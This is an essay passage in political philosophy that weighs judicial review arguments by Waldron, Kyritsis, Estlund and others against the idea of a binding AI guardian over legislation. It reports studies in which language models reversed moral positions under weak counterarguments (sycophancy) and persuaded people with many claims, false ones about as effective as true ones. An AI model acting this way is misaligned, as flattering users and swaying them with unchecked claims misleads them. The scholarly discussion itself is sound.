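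This is a strong objection to Fallon's choice of institution. Fallon needs a second reviewer with a different perspective, and randomly chosen citizens would have one too. He can reply that judges are trained to care about inherited rights and have no election to win, but he does not show that their perspective is more useful than the alternatives. Hutchinson would object even more to a binding AI guardian than to a court, because he distrusts all elite power, including that of corporations, and the guardian's makers would be another elite.

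### Whether an AI reviewer would make different mistakes

Fallon was writing about courts, but his reasoning can also apply to a binding AI guardian. The guardian would have to notice violations that legislators miss without striking down too many sound laws, but it would not have to reason about rights better than legislators do.

These are separate abilities, and an ordinary accuracy test might not distinguish them. Suppose testers give a guardian all 100 bills that would violate rights, and it identifies 60. If its mistakes are independent of the legislature's, it will catch about 24 of the 40 that the legislature enacted. But it might instead identify 52 of the 60 that the legislature rejected and only eight of the 40 that became law. It would score 60 percent in both cases, but with the same 70 mistaken strikes, the break-even figure would be 2.9 in the first case and 8.75 in the second.

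The guardian and the legislature are more likely to make the same mistakes if the same AI models help to write and debate the laws. Some congressional staff already draft bills with AI, and they could also use a model to brief members on objections. If the guardian ran on that model, and the model didn't flag that a housing rule would shut out families who travel for work, the drafters would get no warning, the opposition's briefing would omit the problem, and the guardian would let the law stand. Building the guardian on another company's model would make shared mistakes less likely, but probably wouldn't eliminate them.

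Shared habits of thought might also make the guardian strike down fewer sound laws. If it caught eight violations and struck down only 20 sound laws, its break-even figure would be 2.5, slightly better than the court's. It would then do little harm, but it would leave 32 of the 40 violations in force. Citizens might also trust the laws too much because a second reviewer had approved them.

Judges also share blind spots with legislators, as the Supreme Court showed when it allowed the internment of Japanese Americans. In some ways an AI system might differ from a legislature more than judges do. It could compare a bill with every statute in force, which no member has time to do. Models trained on case law would also have absorbed historical understandings of rights, one of the two advantages Fallon finds in judges. The other is seeing a law's unforeseen effects, which models could not do if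 they reviewed bills before anyone had lived under them.

It would be hard to measure how far the mistakes overlap. Researchers could test a model on old laws that legislators supported at the time and nearly everyone now condemns, but if the model was trained on recent text, that text includes the later condemnation. The model may therefore recognise the injustice of internment without being able to spot a comparable injustice in a new bill. Using a model trained only on text from before the law would be fairer, but would reveal little about the blind spots of current models.

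Even a guardian that began with different blind spots could lose its value as a second check if legislators could consult it in advance. Drafters would have an incentive to submit a bill privately and revise it until the guardian approved. This would usefully remove some violations, but the guardian's veto would then catch almost nothing, because the bills that reached formal review would be those in which it could find nothing wrong.

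## Kyritsis's reply: legislators and judges as joint trustees

Fallon accepts that citizens may lose something when a court overrules their legislature, but argues that better protection of rights can be worth the loss. Dimitrios Kyritsis, a constitutional theorist at the University of Essex, doubts that the citizens' complaint applies only to courts. In *Representation and Waldron's Objection to Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that elected legislators have the same kind of advantage over ordinary citizens as judges do. He later developed a fuller account in which courts and legislatures share the work of governing.

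### Proxies and trustees

As Kyritsis summarises it, Waldron's objection is that judicial review gives a few judges' views "superior voting weight" to those of ordinary citizens. Kyritsis asks whether legislators' views also have greater weight than citizens' views. The answer depends on what kind of representatives legislators are.

A proxy votes as the people she represents would vote. If 60,000 of the 100,000 voters in her district want a ban on racist abuse, she votes for the ban. A trustee votes for whatever she thinks is in her constituents' interest. She may listen to the 60,000 and still vote against the ban, so her opinion counts for more than all of theirs.

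Kyritsis thinks legislators are trustees, who may have a duty to heed their constituents' convictions but must also use their own judgment. His argument has four steps.

1. Waldron objects to judicial review because it gives the views of a few officials more weight than the views of ordinary citizens.
2. Legislators are trustees, so representative government also gives the views of a few officials more weight.
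3. Waldron does not object to this in legislators.
4. So the extra weight cannot by itself be what is wrong with judicial review.

The British Parliament illustrated step 2 in the 1960s when it abolished the death penalty for murder, although polls showed that most of the public wanted to keep it. Members acting as proxies for the public would have kept it.

In *Justifying constitutional review in the legitimacy register*, Kyritsis (2020) says that this argument only removes an objection to judicial review, and that giving power to any official still needs a justification. A hereditary king's opinions also have superior weight, and nobody would defend his rule by pointing out that legislators' opinions do too. The justification for legislators is that they represent the voters, and for judges it is their independence. Legislators who use their own judgment may use it badly, so a society has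 reason to check them. Kyritsis argued in 2006 that judges are well suited to this because the legislature cannot put enough political pressure on them to turn them into its instrument.

### What elections change

Waldron can accept that legislators are trustees, because he claimed only that citizens have an equal say in choosing representatives, who must later face the voters again. That claim is consistent with a representative having more influence over a law than a citizen does.

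Kyritsis goes too far when he says that Waldron's objection gives as much reason to reject representative democracy as judicial review. Elections reduce the inequality between citizens and officials, even if they do not remove it. Suppose the members of a club elect a treasurer, and a past treasurer appointed an auditor for life, with the power to cancel payments. Both officers have more control over the club's money than an ordinary member, but the members can replace only the treasurer. They may have good reasons to want the auditor, but those must differ from their reasons for accepting the treasurer. Kyritsis agrees that courts likewise need a separate justification.

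How much they reduce it is partly a question of fact. In *Democracy and Judicial Review*, the political philosopher Annabelle Lever cites Bingham Powell's research on elections in majoritarian systems. A party or pre-election alliance won a clear majority of votes in only two of forty-five elections, in Australia in 1975 and in France in 1981. In about a tenth of cases, the party with the most votes came second in seats. Lever adds that elections are too infrequent, and involve too many issues, to be a good way of holding legislators to account for violating rights.

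Eisgruber thinks voters are part of the problem. He describes "voter" as a political office with its own incentives. Voters choose among a few candidates, do not have to give reasons, and know that one vote will almost never decide the result, so they have little reason to study the issues. Most people also think it acceptable for a voter to vote for their own financial interests, though the same person on a jury must not decide a case that way.

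These facts show that voters control legislators only loosely. But a legislator who votes against a popular ban on racist abuse knows that an opponent can attack her for it at the next election. A judge with life tenure has no such worry, so Waldron's comparison still favours the legislature, though by less than he suggests.

### Whether practice settles what representation is

Bello Hutt (2019), in *Political representation as a regulative ideal*, rejects step 2. He argues that "trustee" and "proxy" are ideals for judging political practice, while Kyritsis treats them as descriptions of it. Evidence that legislators follow their own judgment does not refute someone who thinks they ought to follow the voters more closely, just as evidence that most drivers speed does not show that the speed limit is wrong.

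Kyritsis replies that he does more than report what legislators do. He follows Dworkin's method of interpretation, in which a good account of a practice must fit what people commonly recognise as part of it and show what makes it worthwhile. He thinks the trustee account does both. Voters' wishes limit what legislators can do, while independent judgment lets legislators adopt moral reforms that the public has not yet asked for. Critics may still want to change the practice, he says, but a reform strict enough to remove judicial review in the name of political equality would also remove much of representative government.

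This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks legislators should be proxies, but Waldron does not seem to hold that view. He prefers legislatures to referendums because their members debate, and debate would achieve little if members could not change their minds. Kyritsis's account even partly supports Waldron. If legislators have authority because they combine independent judgment with a limit set by voters, judges lack that kind of authority, since voters set no such limit on them. The case for courts then depends on the value of their independence.

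### Governing as a joint project

In two books, *Shared Authority* (2015) and *Where Our Protection Lies* (2017), Kyritsis treats governing as a joint project in which courts and legislatures have different tasks and each must respect the other's role. He tries to avoid casting judges either as heroes defending liberty or as enemies of the people. Scholars of the last century tended to do one or the other, according to Aileen Kavanagh's *Constitutionalism beyond Manicheanism*.

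In a later chapter, *Legitimacy and the Misguided Quest for a Representative Constitutional Court*, he argues that we should assign tasks by looking at an institution's features, such as who belongs to it and how it makes decisions, and asking whether giving it a task would make the whole government more legitimate. Elected legislatures embody political equality, so they should have a large role. Executive agencies have a chain of command because we want them to act quickly, and courts are independent because we want impartial decisions.

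Kyritsis therefore accepts that political equality demands a major role for elected bodies, but denies that every law must get its authority from the people. He argues that the state's power is so great that relying on a single source of legitimacy would be dangerous. He cites Waldron's own view that the separation of powers should prevent any one person or body from holding too much power.

Sharing a task requires deference, which means giving weight to another institution's decision. Kyritsis distinguishes two kinds. With epistemic deference, a court treats the legislature's decision as evidence of the right answer, perhaps because a committee spent a year studying the problem. With robust deference, the court gives the decision weight because the legislature had the authority to make it, even if the court's own reasoning seems better. Kyritsis thinks courts owe the legislature robust deference,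 according to the introduction to a symposium on his 2017 book, published in Revus' *Varia* (2019). On this view, people's legal rights may fall short of the rights they morally ought to have, and courts may correct only some of the legislature's mistakes.

In *Why legislatures owe deference to the courts* (2019), the legal philosopher Alon Harel argues, conversely, that legislatures should sometimes defer to courts even when judges know less than legislators, because judges embody the idea that individual rights do not depend on the majority's feelings. If a legislature leaves flag-burning legal, it may simply have decided that a ban would be inconvenient, but a court that strikes down a ban makes clear that the legislature had no power to pass one.

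Kyritsis accepts that legislatures might owe courts deference, but he does not accept that strong review is always required. He points out that countries with weak review have not abandoned their commitment to rights. A legislature can have a duty to respect a right without any other body having the power to enforce that duty. Kyritsis also thinks that a citizen at the mercy of a judge has some of the same reasons to worry as a citizen at the mercy of a majority. He regards strong review as a legitimate option in some countries and circumstances but not in others.

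This account gives courts a role in government but does not show that they need the last word. A court with weak review is just as independent as one with strong review, and the legislature could give its findings serious weight and still decide for itself. Waldron could accept most of this. Legislators might ignore the court when its check on them was most needed, but in the core case they act in good faith, so this should happen less often.

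### Judges as representatives

Other defenders of courts argue that judges represent the people too. Eisgruber, in *Constitutional Self-Government and Judicial Review*, starts from the claim that democracy is government by the whole people, of whom a majority is only a part. If 51 percent of citizens want stadiums and 49 percent want museums, the government should spend some money on each. Moral questions can't be divided this way. Few people would accept, for example, a law that banned abortion only in odd-numbered years. Eisgruber argues that governments should decide such questions on moral grounds that have some popular appeal.

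Eisgruber thinks American judges are often better placed to do this than legislators, because they have secure jobs and do not need votes. He also thinks it matters that politicians choose them partly for their political views, since this keeps their convictions within the mainstream. But Kyritsis notes that most countries choose constitutional judges less politically. Eisgruber's argument also depends on self-interest distorting the decisions of voters and legislators, but Waldron assumes that most disagreement about rights in the core case is sincere, which leaves judges with a smaller advantage.

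Lawrence Sager, an American constitutional scholar who influenced Eisgruber, describes judges as partners of the people who wrote the constitution. Judges contribute their own moral judgment instead of just carrying out instructions. Sager also thinks courts should leave legislatures to meet some of the constitution's demands, which is close to Kyritsis's division of labour.

Lever argues that courts have democratic virtues of their own, without claiming that judges protect rights better. Judges publish their reasons, and lawyers can test those reasons by bringing new cases. Precedent makes it harder to favour one litigant, because each decision limits what judges can do in later ones. Judges also depend on others to enforce their rulings. Lever borrows a comparison of public opinion to a bungee cord, which lets judges stray some distance before pulling them back.

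Lever defends strong review mainly as a form of participation, because it lets citizens challenge their government in court as they can challenge one another. She also answers Waldron's suspicion that people go to court to gain more influence than their votes would give them. She points out that some injustices are terrible for the people who suffer them but too small to get much of a legislature's time. Until 1973, for example, married and divorced mothers in Britain had no legal right to consent to surgery for their own children. The law changed partly because one member of Parliament, Joan Vickers, used a private member's bill to publicise the problem.

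This is a good reason to let citizens bring complaints about rights to court, but a weaker reason to give courts the last word. The legislature can still change the law for the future after one citizen loses a lawsuit to another, but an ordinary majority cannot do so after a government loses under strong review. A declaration like those British courts can now make would also have drawn attention to the guardianship law. Lever objects that a government can ignore such a declaration, leaving the wronged citizen without a remedy. Waldron accepts this real drawback of weak review so that the citizens' representatives can disagree with the court.

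The German legal theorist Robert Alexy thinks instead that courts represent people through argument, because a court that gives sound reasons speaks for citizens as rational people. Kyritsis replies that Alexy has to choose whether the court's reasons must be correct or only plausible. If they must be correct, then their correctness gives the ruling its force, and representation adds nothing. If they need only be plausible, it is unclear why a citizen who finds them badly wrong should regard the decision as her own.

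Alexy's account would also make it surprisingly easy for a machine to represent people. A binding AI guardian that gave sound arguments would seem to meet his standard, even though no citizen had chosen it or could remove it. If Kyritsis is right, better arguments would not make the guardian a representative, and we would have to ask instead whether it could serve as the legislature's partner.

### Whether an AI system could be a partner

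Kyritsis does not discuss AI, but his account suggests that a partner in government must hold an office and answer for how it uses its power. It must also defer to other institutions and have a claim to their deference.

A law could easily give an AI system's findings legal force, just as some laws already let a formula, such as an inflation index, change what the state pays out. But an index does not hold an office, because it has no duties to neglect and no position to lose. Judges are independent largely because the law prevents anyone from threatening their careers over a ruling. An AI system has no career to threaten, but anyone able to retrain or replace it could change its rulings more thoroughly than they could change a judge's by threatening her.

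If the legislature had that power, the guardian could become its instrument, the danger Kyritsis wants an independent court to avoid. If a company had the power, it would have some control over legislation. The law could instead forbid changes to the system for ten years and let an independent board choose the next one. That would move much of the power to the board, and a citizen could ask why its members should have it.

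The guardian might be more answerable than judges in some ways. It could publish its reasons and might follow precedent more consistently. Lever grants that a judge's published opinion may not give her real reasons, and values opinions mainly because other people can challenge them. An AI system's stated reasons may not explain its decision either, but people could challenge them in the same way. Auditors could also run tests that would be impossible with a judge, such as rerunning a case a thousand times with only the litigant's religion changed.

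But public criticism restrains judges partly because they have something to lose. A judge who reasons badly may face embarrassment, defiance by other officials or, in extreme cases, impeachment. If an AI guardian reasoned badly, its makers or operators would be the ones to answer for it, since they might lose money or reputation. The losing citizen did not elect them either, and they could truthfully say they had not made the decision.

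It seems easier to build an AI guardian that defers. Suppose it estimates a 97 percent chance that a ban on religious dress for teachers violates a right. Its designers could tell it to strike down a law only when its estimate is above 95 percent. This would make it cautious, but it would still strike down the ban based on its own estimate. Under robust deference, it might have to uphold the ban despite that estimate, because the legislature had debated the question openly and reached a view that reasonable people hold.

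Designers could write a rule of this kind. Kyritsis gives a reason to favor fixed rules, because he thinks a legitimate state needs stable allocations of power that citizens can rely on. But someone would have to decide which views count as reasonable. If the guardian decided, its deference would again depend on its own judgment. Judges have the same problem, but they can adjust their deference as their relationship with the legislature changes.

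It is hardest to see why a legislature should defer to the guardian. Epistemic deference would require evidence that the guardian reasons well about disputed rights, and testers would struggle to produce it. Robust deference would require a reason to respect the ruling because of its source. Harel's argument might supply one, since a guardian could state as clearly as a court that the legislature had exceeded its power. But his argument also relies on the special role of judges, and it is unclear whether a machine could take on that role. Kyritsis's worry about being at another's mercy would apply to both the guardian and the people who control it.

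Kyritsis also thinks an arrangement can gain legitimacy because a political community has settled on it, provided it meets certain other conditions. Many constitutional courts have a history of this kind. A new AI guardian might acquire one if citizens accepted its rulings for long enough, but it would lack one in its first years, when it most needed the legislature to respect those rulings.

### AI on a court's staff

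An AI system could instead assist human judges, much as law clerks do. It might find precedents, point out weaknesses in the arguments and draft opinions, while the judges decided each case and signed the ruling. The Czech Constitutional Court's chatbot, which searches the court's own decisions, is a modest example of such assistance. On Kyritsis's account, this arrangement keeps the partnership between the legislature and the judges intact, because judges still hold the office and answer for their decisions. But Waldron's objection remains as strong as before, because the citizen still loses to a few judges, however good their research.

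The arrangement would change if judges routinely adopted the system's drafts. Many judges already rely on their clerks' drafts, but clerks differ from one another and usually move on after a year or two. A single AI system could push every court in a country in the same direction for much longer.

It would be hard to tell from the outside whether this was happening. If judges accepted the draft's conclusion in 98 cases out of 100, the drafts might be excellent, or the judges might have stopped checking them. A court could find out by having judges in a randomly chosen half of its cases record a provisional view before reading the draft. If those views matched the draft in only 75 cases out of 100, reading the draft first would be changing the judges' conclusions in about 23 cases out of 100. Some of those changes might come from good arguments in the draft, and the judges should be able to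 explain which arguments persuaded them.

Legislators would have less reason to defer to a ruling that an AI system had drafted and the judges had signed without examining. Robust deference depends on who made the decision, and the judges would hardly have made this one. A court could publish the AI system's draft alongside its ruling, so that legislators and citizens could see what the judges had changed.

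## Whether a better moral reasoner would end reasonable disagreement

Most of the arguments so far have treated an AI reviewer as another fallible body, whose mistakes might differ from those of judges or legislators. Suppose instead that an AI system reasoned about rights much better than they do. Waldron concedes that such a clear superiority would weigh "very heavily indeed".

His argument starts from reasonable disagreement about rights, so it would also fail if the truth about rights became undeniable, since people who kept denying it would no longer be disagreeing reasonably. An AI system might therefore defeat the argument by being the better judge of rights or by making the truth about them plain to everyone, but it could be the better judge without anyone being able to tell.

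### Why moral truth does not settle who decides

Waldron argues that the existence of a right answer to a moral question is not enough to justify judicial review. Moral realism is the view that some moral judgments are objectively true and others false, whatever anyone believes. A defender of courts might invoke it in the hope that a judge who reports a moral fact is not imposing a personal preference, but Waldron holds that the truth or falsity of realism "makes no difference to the justification of judicial review". He published the argument in 1992, largely repeated it in *Moral Truth and Judicial Review* (1998), and included it in *Law and Disagreement*.

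If moral realism is true, judges who strike down a ban on flag-burning are imposing their belief about a moral fact. But the legislators who passed the ban, and the voters who elected them, also had beliefs about that fact. Waldron says that without an account of how to tell which belief is more accurate, it still seems arbitrary and undemocratic for a few people to impose theirs on everyone else. By "arbitrary" he mainly means that the decision lacks political legitimacy, so careful reasoning by the judges would not remove the problem.

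Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, objects that realists have offered many accounts of how to tell which moral views are true. A utilitarian, for example, thinks that the development of utilitarian ethics is progress towards the truth. If Waldron means that none of these accounts succeeds, he has to reject what many realists say, and Murray complains that this draws Waldron into the debate he calls irrelevant.

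Waldron could avoid most of this trouble by claiming only that the people in the dispute share no test. Even if the utilitarian's test is correct, an opponent who thinks that some rights hold whatever their effect on welfare has no reason to accept its results. But a society that lacks a shared test now could come to have one, and AI might help to bring that about.

Murray is a sceptic about moral truth. He thinks nobody can show that one person's moral beliefs are more accurate than another's, and he points out that this also leaves open why legislators' beliefs should prevail. If he is right, a "better moral reasoner" could only be better informed or more consistent, and nobody could defend a binding AI guardian by claiming that it finds the truth about rights.

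Disagreement does not show that he is right. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines several arguments from disagreement against realism and concludes that some clearly fail and that others raise a challenge realists may well be able to meet. People could therefore go on disagreeing with an AI system that had the right answer.

### The case for deferring to a better judge

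Raz's view that a society should choose institutions by their results fits his general theory of authority. According to his normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if following his instructions would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. A diabetic, for example, has reason to take the right dose of insulin. If she gets the dose right more often by following a nurse's schedule than by guessing from how she feels, the schedule has authority for her. She should follow it rather than weigh it against her guesses, because they are right less often.

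She does not need to understand how the nurse worked out the schedule. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Raz's theory requires only that people be able to assess an authority's track record.

Partial deference would not help. Suppose a legislature judges correctly whether a bill violates a right 60 percent of the time, a guardian does so 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 44 bills in every 100, and the guardian will be right about 32 of those. If the legislators follow the guardian only when they already agree with it, they will still be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if they always follow it. They may feel just as certain in the 32 disagreements in which they are wrong as in the 12 in which they are right.

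Raz adds the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but she still has reason to make the choice herself. Waldron could say that citizens have a similar reason to settle disputes about rights themselves. Raz would probably disagree, but the claim is consistent with his theory of authority.

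The example also assumes that everyone knows the two success rates. In a real dispute the legislators would know only that they and the guardian disagreed.

### Why the expert is not the boss

The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge. A neighbour who has studied nutrition may know what your family should eat, but that does not entitle him to remove food from your fridge. In Rost's summary, even an agent that demonstrably produces better policies has not shown by doing so that it has the right to govern.

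Estlund grants that there are truths about justice and that some people know them better than others, but he argues that nobody may rule over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. He means "qualified" to exclude only unreasonable views. For any proposed group of experts, he thinks some qualified citizens will doubt that these are the right people. He used this argument against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people may share a bias that cancels out the benefit of their education, and a citizen can reasonably worry about this without being able to name it.

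An AI guardian might also be biased. Its developers choose how to train it, and some groups have written far more of the training text than others. Tests might not reveal a bias in its answers about property or religion. By Estlund's standard, citizens who suspect such a bias could reject the guardian's authority without first proving that the bias exists.

The reach of Estlund's objection depends largely on who counts as qualified. If every sincere person does, no government passes the test, because some sincere people reject even majority rule. Estlund thinks that democracy does pass, because it is fair and does better than chance at reaching just decisions. If only people who assess evidence properly count as qualified, a guardian with an overwhelming record might pass too, since doubting it would no longer be a qualified view. So his objection rules out a guardian whose superiority people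 can reasonably doubt, but it is less clear whether it rules out one whose superiority is beyond reasonable doubt.

Older objections to rule by experts may also depend on the experts being human. Robert Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group of people has ever shown. Rost notes that a superintelligent system might appear to meet the knowledge requirement. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group of people deliberating together does better than individual experts, however capable. If this also held for AI, a single system could not be the superior judge. But Rost observes that her argument depends on the minds being of the same general kind, so we do not know whether it extends to a machine with very different abilities.

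Waldron gives expertise more weight than Estlund does. He would treat a clear advantage in finding the truth about rights as a strong consideration to be weighed against equality. Estlund holds that such an advantage gives no authority until the people subject to that authority have a reason for it that they could accept. In practice the two views are close, because Waldron also requires a procedure to be justified by reasons that people on both sides of a dispute can accept.

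### Taking a moral view on trust

People accept a doctor's word about a drug without understanding the chemistry, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with accepting a moral view in the same way. Suppose a legislator votes against a ban on assisted dying and tells a constituent that she has no idea what is wrong with the ban, but that an AI system that is usually correct told her it violates a right. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that such a person lacks moral understanding, meaning a grasp of the reasons that make an act right or wrong, and that people should aim for understanding as well as true beliefs. Without that understanding, the legislator cannot answer an objection or judge for herself whether the next bill has the same fault.

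In later work, Enoch defends deference by arguing that when a mistake would harm other people, someone who refuses better advice in order to think for herself puts them at greater risk for the sake of her own independence. The legislator's vote will affect thousands of dying patients, who might reasonably prefer that she vote correctly by trusting advice rather than wrongly after careful thought.

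His argument is strong when one person must act and has good evidence about the adviser. In a legislature, however, hundreds of members have to explain themselves to constituents and to one another. If most of them voted on trust, there would be little left to debate. A system that set out its reasons would help, because a member who understood the reasons and was convinced would no longer be deferring.

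Waldron doubts that moral skill is the right thing to look for. *Judges as moral reasoners* (Waldron, 2009) suggests that judges may be no better than others at moral questions about rights, because of the setting in which they work rather than any moral ineptitude. Waldron wants moral issues to be addressed in the name of the whole society, which is different from making a personal moral decision. Legislatures can do this by bringing out all the issues and opinions that might matter, whereas courts artificially limit what they consider.

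An AI system might do better than courts here, since it could read every public submission on a bill. Whether it could decide in the society's name depends on its standing in the community, which is separate from how well it reasons.

### A better reasoner that cannot prove it

Suppose a system is better than any court or legislature at questions of rights, but nobody can confirm this. To citizens, its findings are one more set of opinions. Reasonable disagreement continues, and people now also disagree about how far to trust the system. Those who like its ruling on abortion will probably trust it more than those who do not. Waldron's argument about moral truth still applies, because people have no shared way to tell whose belief is more accurate.

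People already have reasons to distrust language models. When Coan and Surden questioned GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus about abortion and affirmative action, the two models gave impressively similar answers. But both reversed themselves in every case when given standard counterarguments, of a kind that Coan and Surden say any first-year law student could formulate. Coan and Surden link this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tailor their answers to what a user seems to want.

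Both models are several generations old, and current ones may hold their positions better. But a good reasoner should be persuaded by good arguments and not by bad ones, and people who disagree about abortion also disagree about which arguments are good.

Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgment removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another. If the wording of a prompt can change the answer, whoever writes the prompt makes part of the decision. A citizen who lost before an AI guardian could then ask why the prompt's writer should have had so much influence.

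### A system that persuades nearly everyone

Citizens might stop disagreeing because an AI system convinced them. There is now good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion across 18,978 conversations.

In the main design, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with either an AI system or a human who argued for the position, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four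 world champions. The debaters chose the positions they expected to argue best, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat (points) | Additional change when AI did the persuading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
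| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI also changed what people did, raising about 15 pence more from each £1 bonus for the charity Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

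These effects would narrow a disagreement without ending it. Suppose 60 of every 100 citizens think a ban on racist abuse is consistent with free speech, and 40 think it is not. If an AI system talked to the 40 and changed the minds of 48 percent, about 21 would still disagree. Most of the change would probably fade too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the participants were paid to take part, and most citizens would not spend 14 minutes talking to a government system about every disputed law.

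The experiments also show why persuading people is different from being right. The AI argued for whatever position the researchers assigned it, whether or not that position was correct. Much of its advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the elite debaters, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false.

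If an AI guardian persuaded nearly everyone, their agreement would be weak evidence that it was right. Reasonable disagreement ends in the relevant sense only if people's own reasoning leads them to agree. People who gave up because they had heard more claims than they could check might still have good, unanswered reasons for their view. People have also agreed on terrible things without any AI influence. A century ago, most people in Britain would have said that sex between men should be a crime.

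Persuasion can still be legitimate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. A citizen who changes her mind because she learns that a ban has led to few prosecutions has responded to a good reason, even if an AI told her.

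Widespread agreement would also make a binding guardian less necessary. If nearly everyone came to think that a ban on flag-burning violates a right, their representatives could repeal it by an ordinary vote. The guardian's power to disable laws matters mainly where persuasion has failed and people still disagree.

### A record that anyone can check

Citizens would have a better reason to trust a system if they could check its record for themselves. Rost argues that this becomes harder as a system becomes more capable than the people it governs, because Raz's test applies only where they can still evaluate its performance independently. But people can sometimes check a system that is more capable than they are. They can see that a chess program wins without understanding its moves, because everyone agrees on what winning is. People don't agree in this way on the right result in a dispute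 about rights, and that would be true even if the system reasoned only slightly better than a judge.

Some of what people dispute can be checked, though. Suppose a system predicts, for each of 50 policing bills over ten years, how often the police would stop people from different ethnic groups and how much crime would fall. If 46 of the predictions are close, legislators can no longer reasonably dismiss its forecasts. Those who supported stop-and-search powers only because they expected the burden to fall evenly would have reason to change their minds if it forecast an uneven one.

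Better forecasts would deal with one of the burdens of judgment, the difficulty of complex evidence, but would do much less about the others. Two people who accept the same forecast may still disagree about how much extra safety would justify stopping innocent people, or about whether the practice counts as discrimination. Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain, because it is disputed how deep moral disagreement goes and what best explains it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*.

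A track record on the moral questions themselves would have to rely on something like later agreement. Suppose a system judges that 40 laws violate rights, and over the next thirty years legislatures repeal 32 of them, with many of the laws' former supporters admitting that the system had been right. That would be some evidence of moral insight, but much weaker evidence if those supporters had spent those years discussing politics with the system, because it might have caused their agreement. A fairer test would compare these former supporters with people who had rarely used the system, though such people may be hard to find when hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week.

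If a system passed even this test, and people on both sides of most disputes accepted the result, they could still reasonably disagree with it about abortion, just as a patient may doubt a diagnosis from a doctor she knows is usually right. But they could no longer reasonably deny that it was the better judge, and they would share a reason to accept its decisions. Waldron's concession would then apply in full, and his case would rest only on citizens' equal say.

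It is hard to know how much weight Waldron would give that advantage. He calls political equality a principle and "not just" a value, which suggests that good results cannot simply outweigh it, yet he allows that failing to respect it might be tolerable if the case from outcomes were convincing. He does not say how large the advantage would have to be. Only part of it would support giving the system binding power, because legislators who knew its record could choose to follow its findings. Binding power would improve outcomes only where legislators knew the record, voted against the findings and were wrong.

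## Judges as fellow citizens, AI systems as outsiders

A citizen could accept that an AI guardian judges rights better than her legislature does and still object to its rulings because she had no say in them. She could object to a court's rulings for the same reason. Whether an AI's ruling against her wrongs her more or less than a court's depends on who the judges are and who controls the AI.

### The two questions put to a machine

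Waldron's losing citizen asks why these people decided the matter without her, and why the members who agreed with her did not get more weight. Defenders of an AI guardian could answer the first question much as defenders of the United States Supreme Court do, by saying that elected legislators would have passed the law that created the guardian and elected officials would have chosen the system. Those officials might even know more about what they were choosing than the people who choose justices, because nominees to the Court usually decline to say how they would rule, while testers could put ten thousand cases to a system before anyone gave it power.

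Waldron finds this answer very weak for a court, and it is no stronger for an AI guardian, which would never face the voters either. The citizen also asks, in Waldron's words, "Why them? Why not me?" The American constitution does not require a justice to be a lawyer, so any citizen could in principle hold the office. That is little comfort, since presidents have appointed only lawyers, but no citizen could have been the AI guardian even in principle.

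When a court rules against a citizen, it can at least show her that some judges took her side. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy by five votes to four. The four dissenters explained why they thought the law unconstitutional, and in 2003 a later Court adopted their conclusion. A single AI guardian would deliver one finding. It could publish the best case for the losing side, or report that it put the odds at 60 to 40, but it would have no dissenting members to continue defending the losing view.

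This is a real loss, but it matters little to Waldron's argument. Counting the justices' votes never treated citizens as equals, so a court gives the citizen no better answer to her second question than an AI guardian does.

### Deciders who live under the law

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who make decisions in a democracy should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be the defendant, judged by someone like him. They call this role-reversibility, and they think it makes judging a form of self-rule. A machine cannot stand trial, so they think judges should be human even if machines reach more accurate verdicts.

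The argument that judges should be subject to the laws they uphold is mainly about trials, but it also fits judicial review. A judge who upholds a ban on flag-burning may not burn a flag either, and a judge who upholds a police power to stop and search people may herself be stopped on her way home. Neither ruling would restrict an AI guardian, which has no wish to burn a flag and cannot be stopped on the street.

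Judges are often less exposed to their own rulings than this suggests. A male judge who upholds a limit on abortion will never need an abortion, and a judge who is a citizen by birth will not face deportation. If role-reversibility requires a realistic chance of changing places, many judges fail it in the cases that matter most. Judges pass if it requires only that the law apply to them as it does to everyone else, but the test then protects people much less, because a law against sleeping in parks also applies equally to a judge and a homeless man.

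Even the weaker version of the test distinguishes a court from an AI guardian, but it gives judges no special claim to decide. They pass it because they are citizens, and so do the other 250 million people whom the law binds. Someone who finds role-reversibility attractive therefore has a reason to prefer a court to an AI guardian, and at least as good a reason to prefer an elected legislature to a court.

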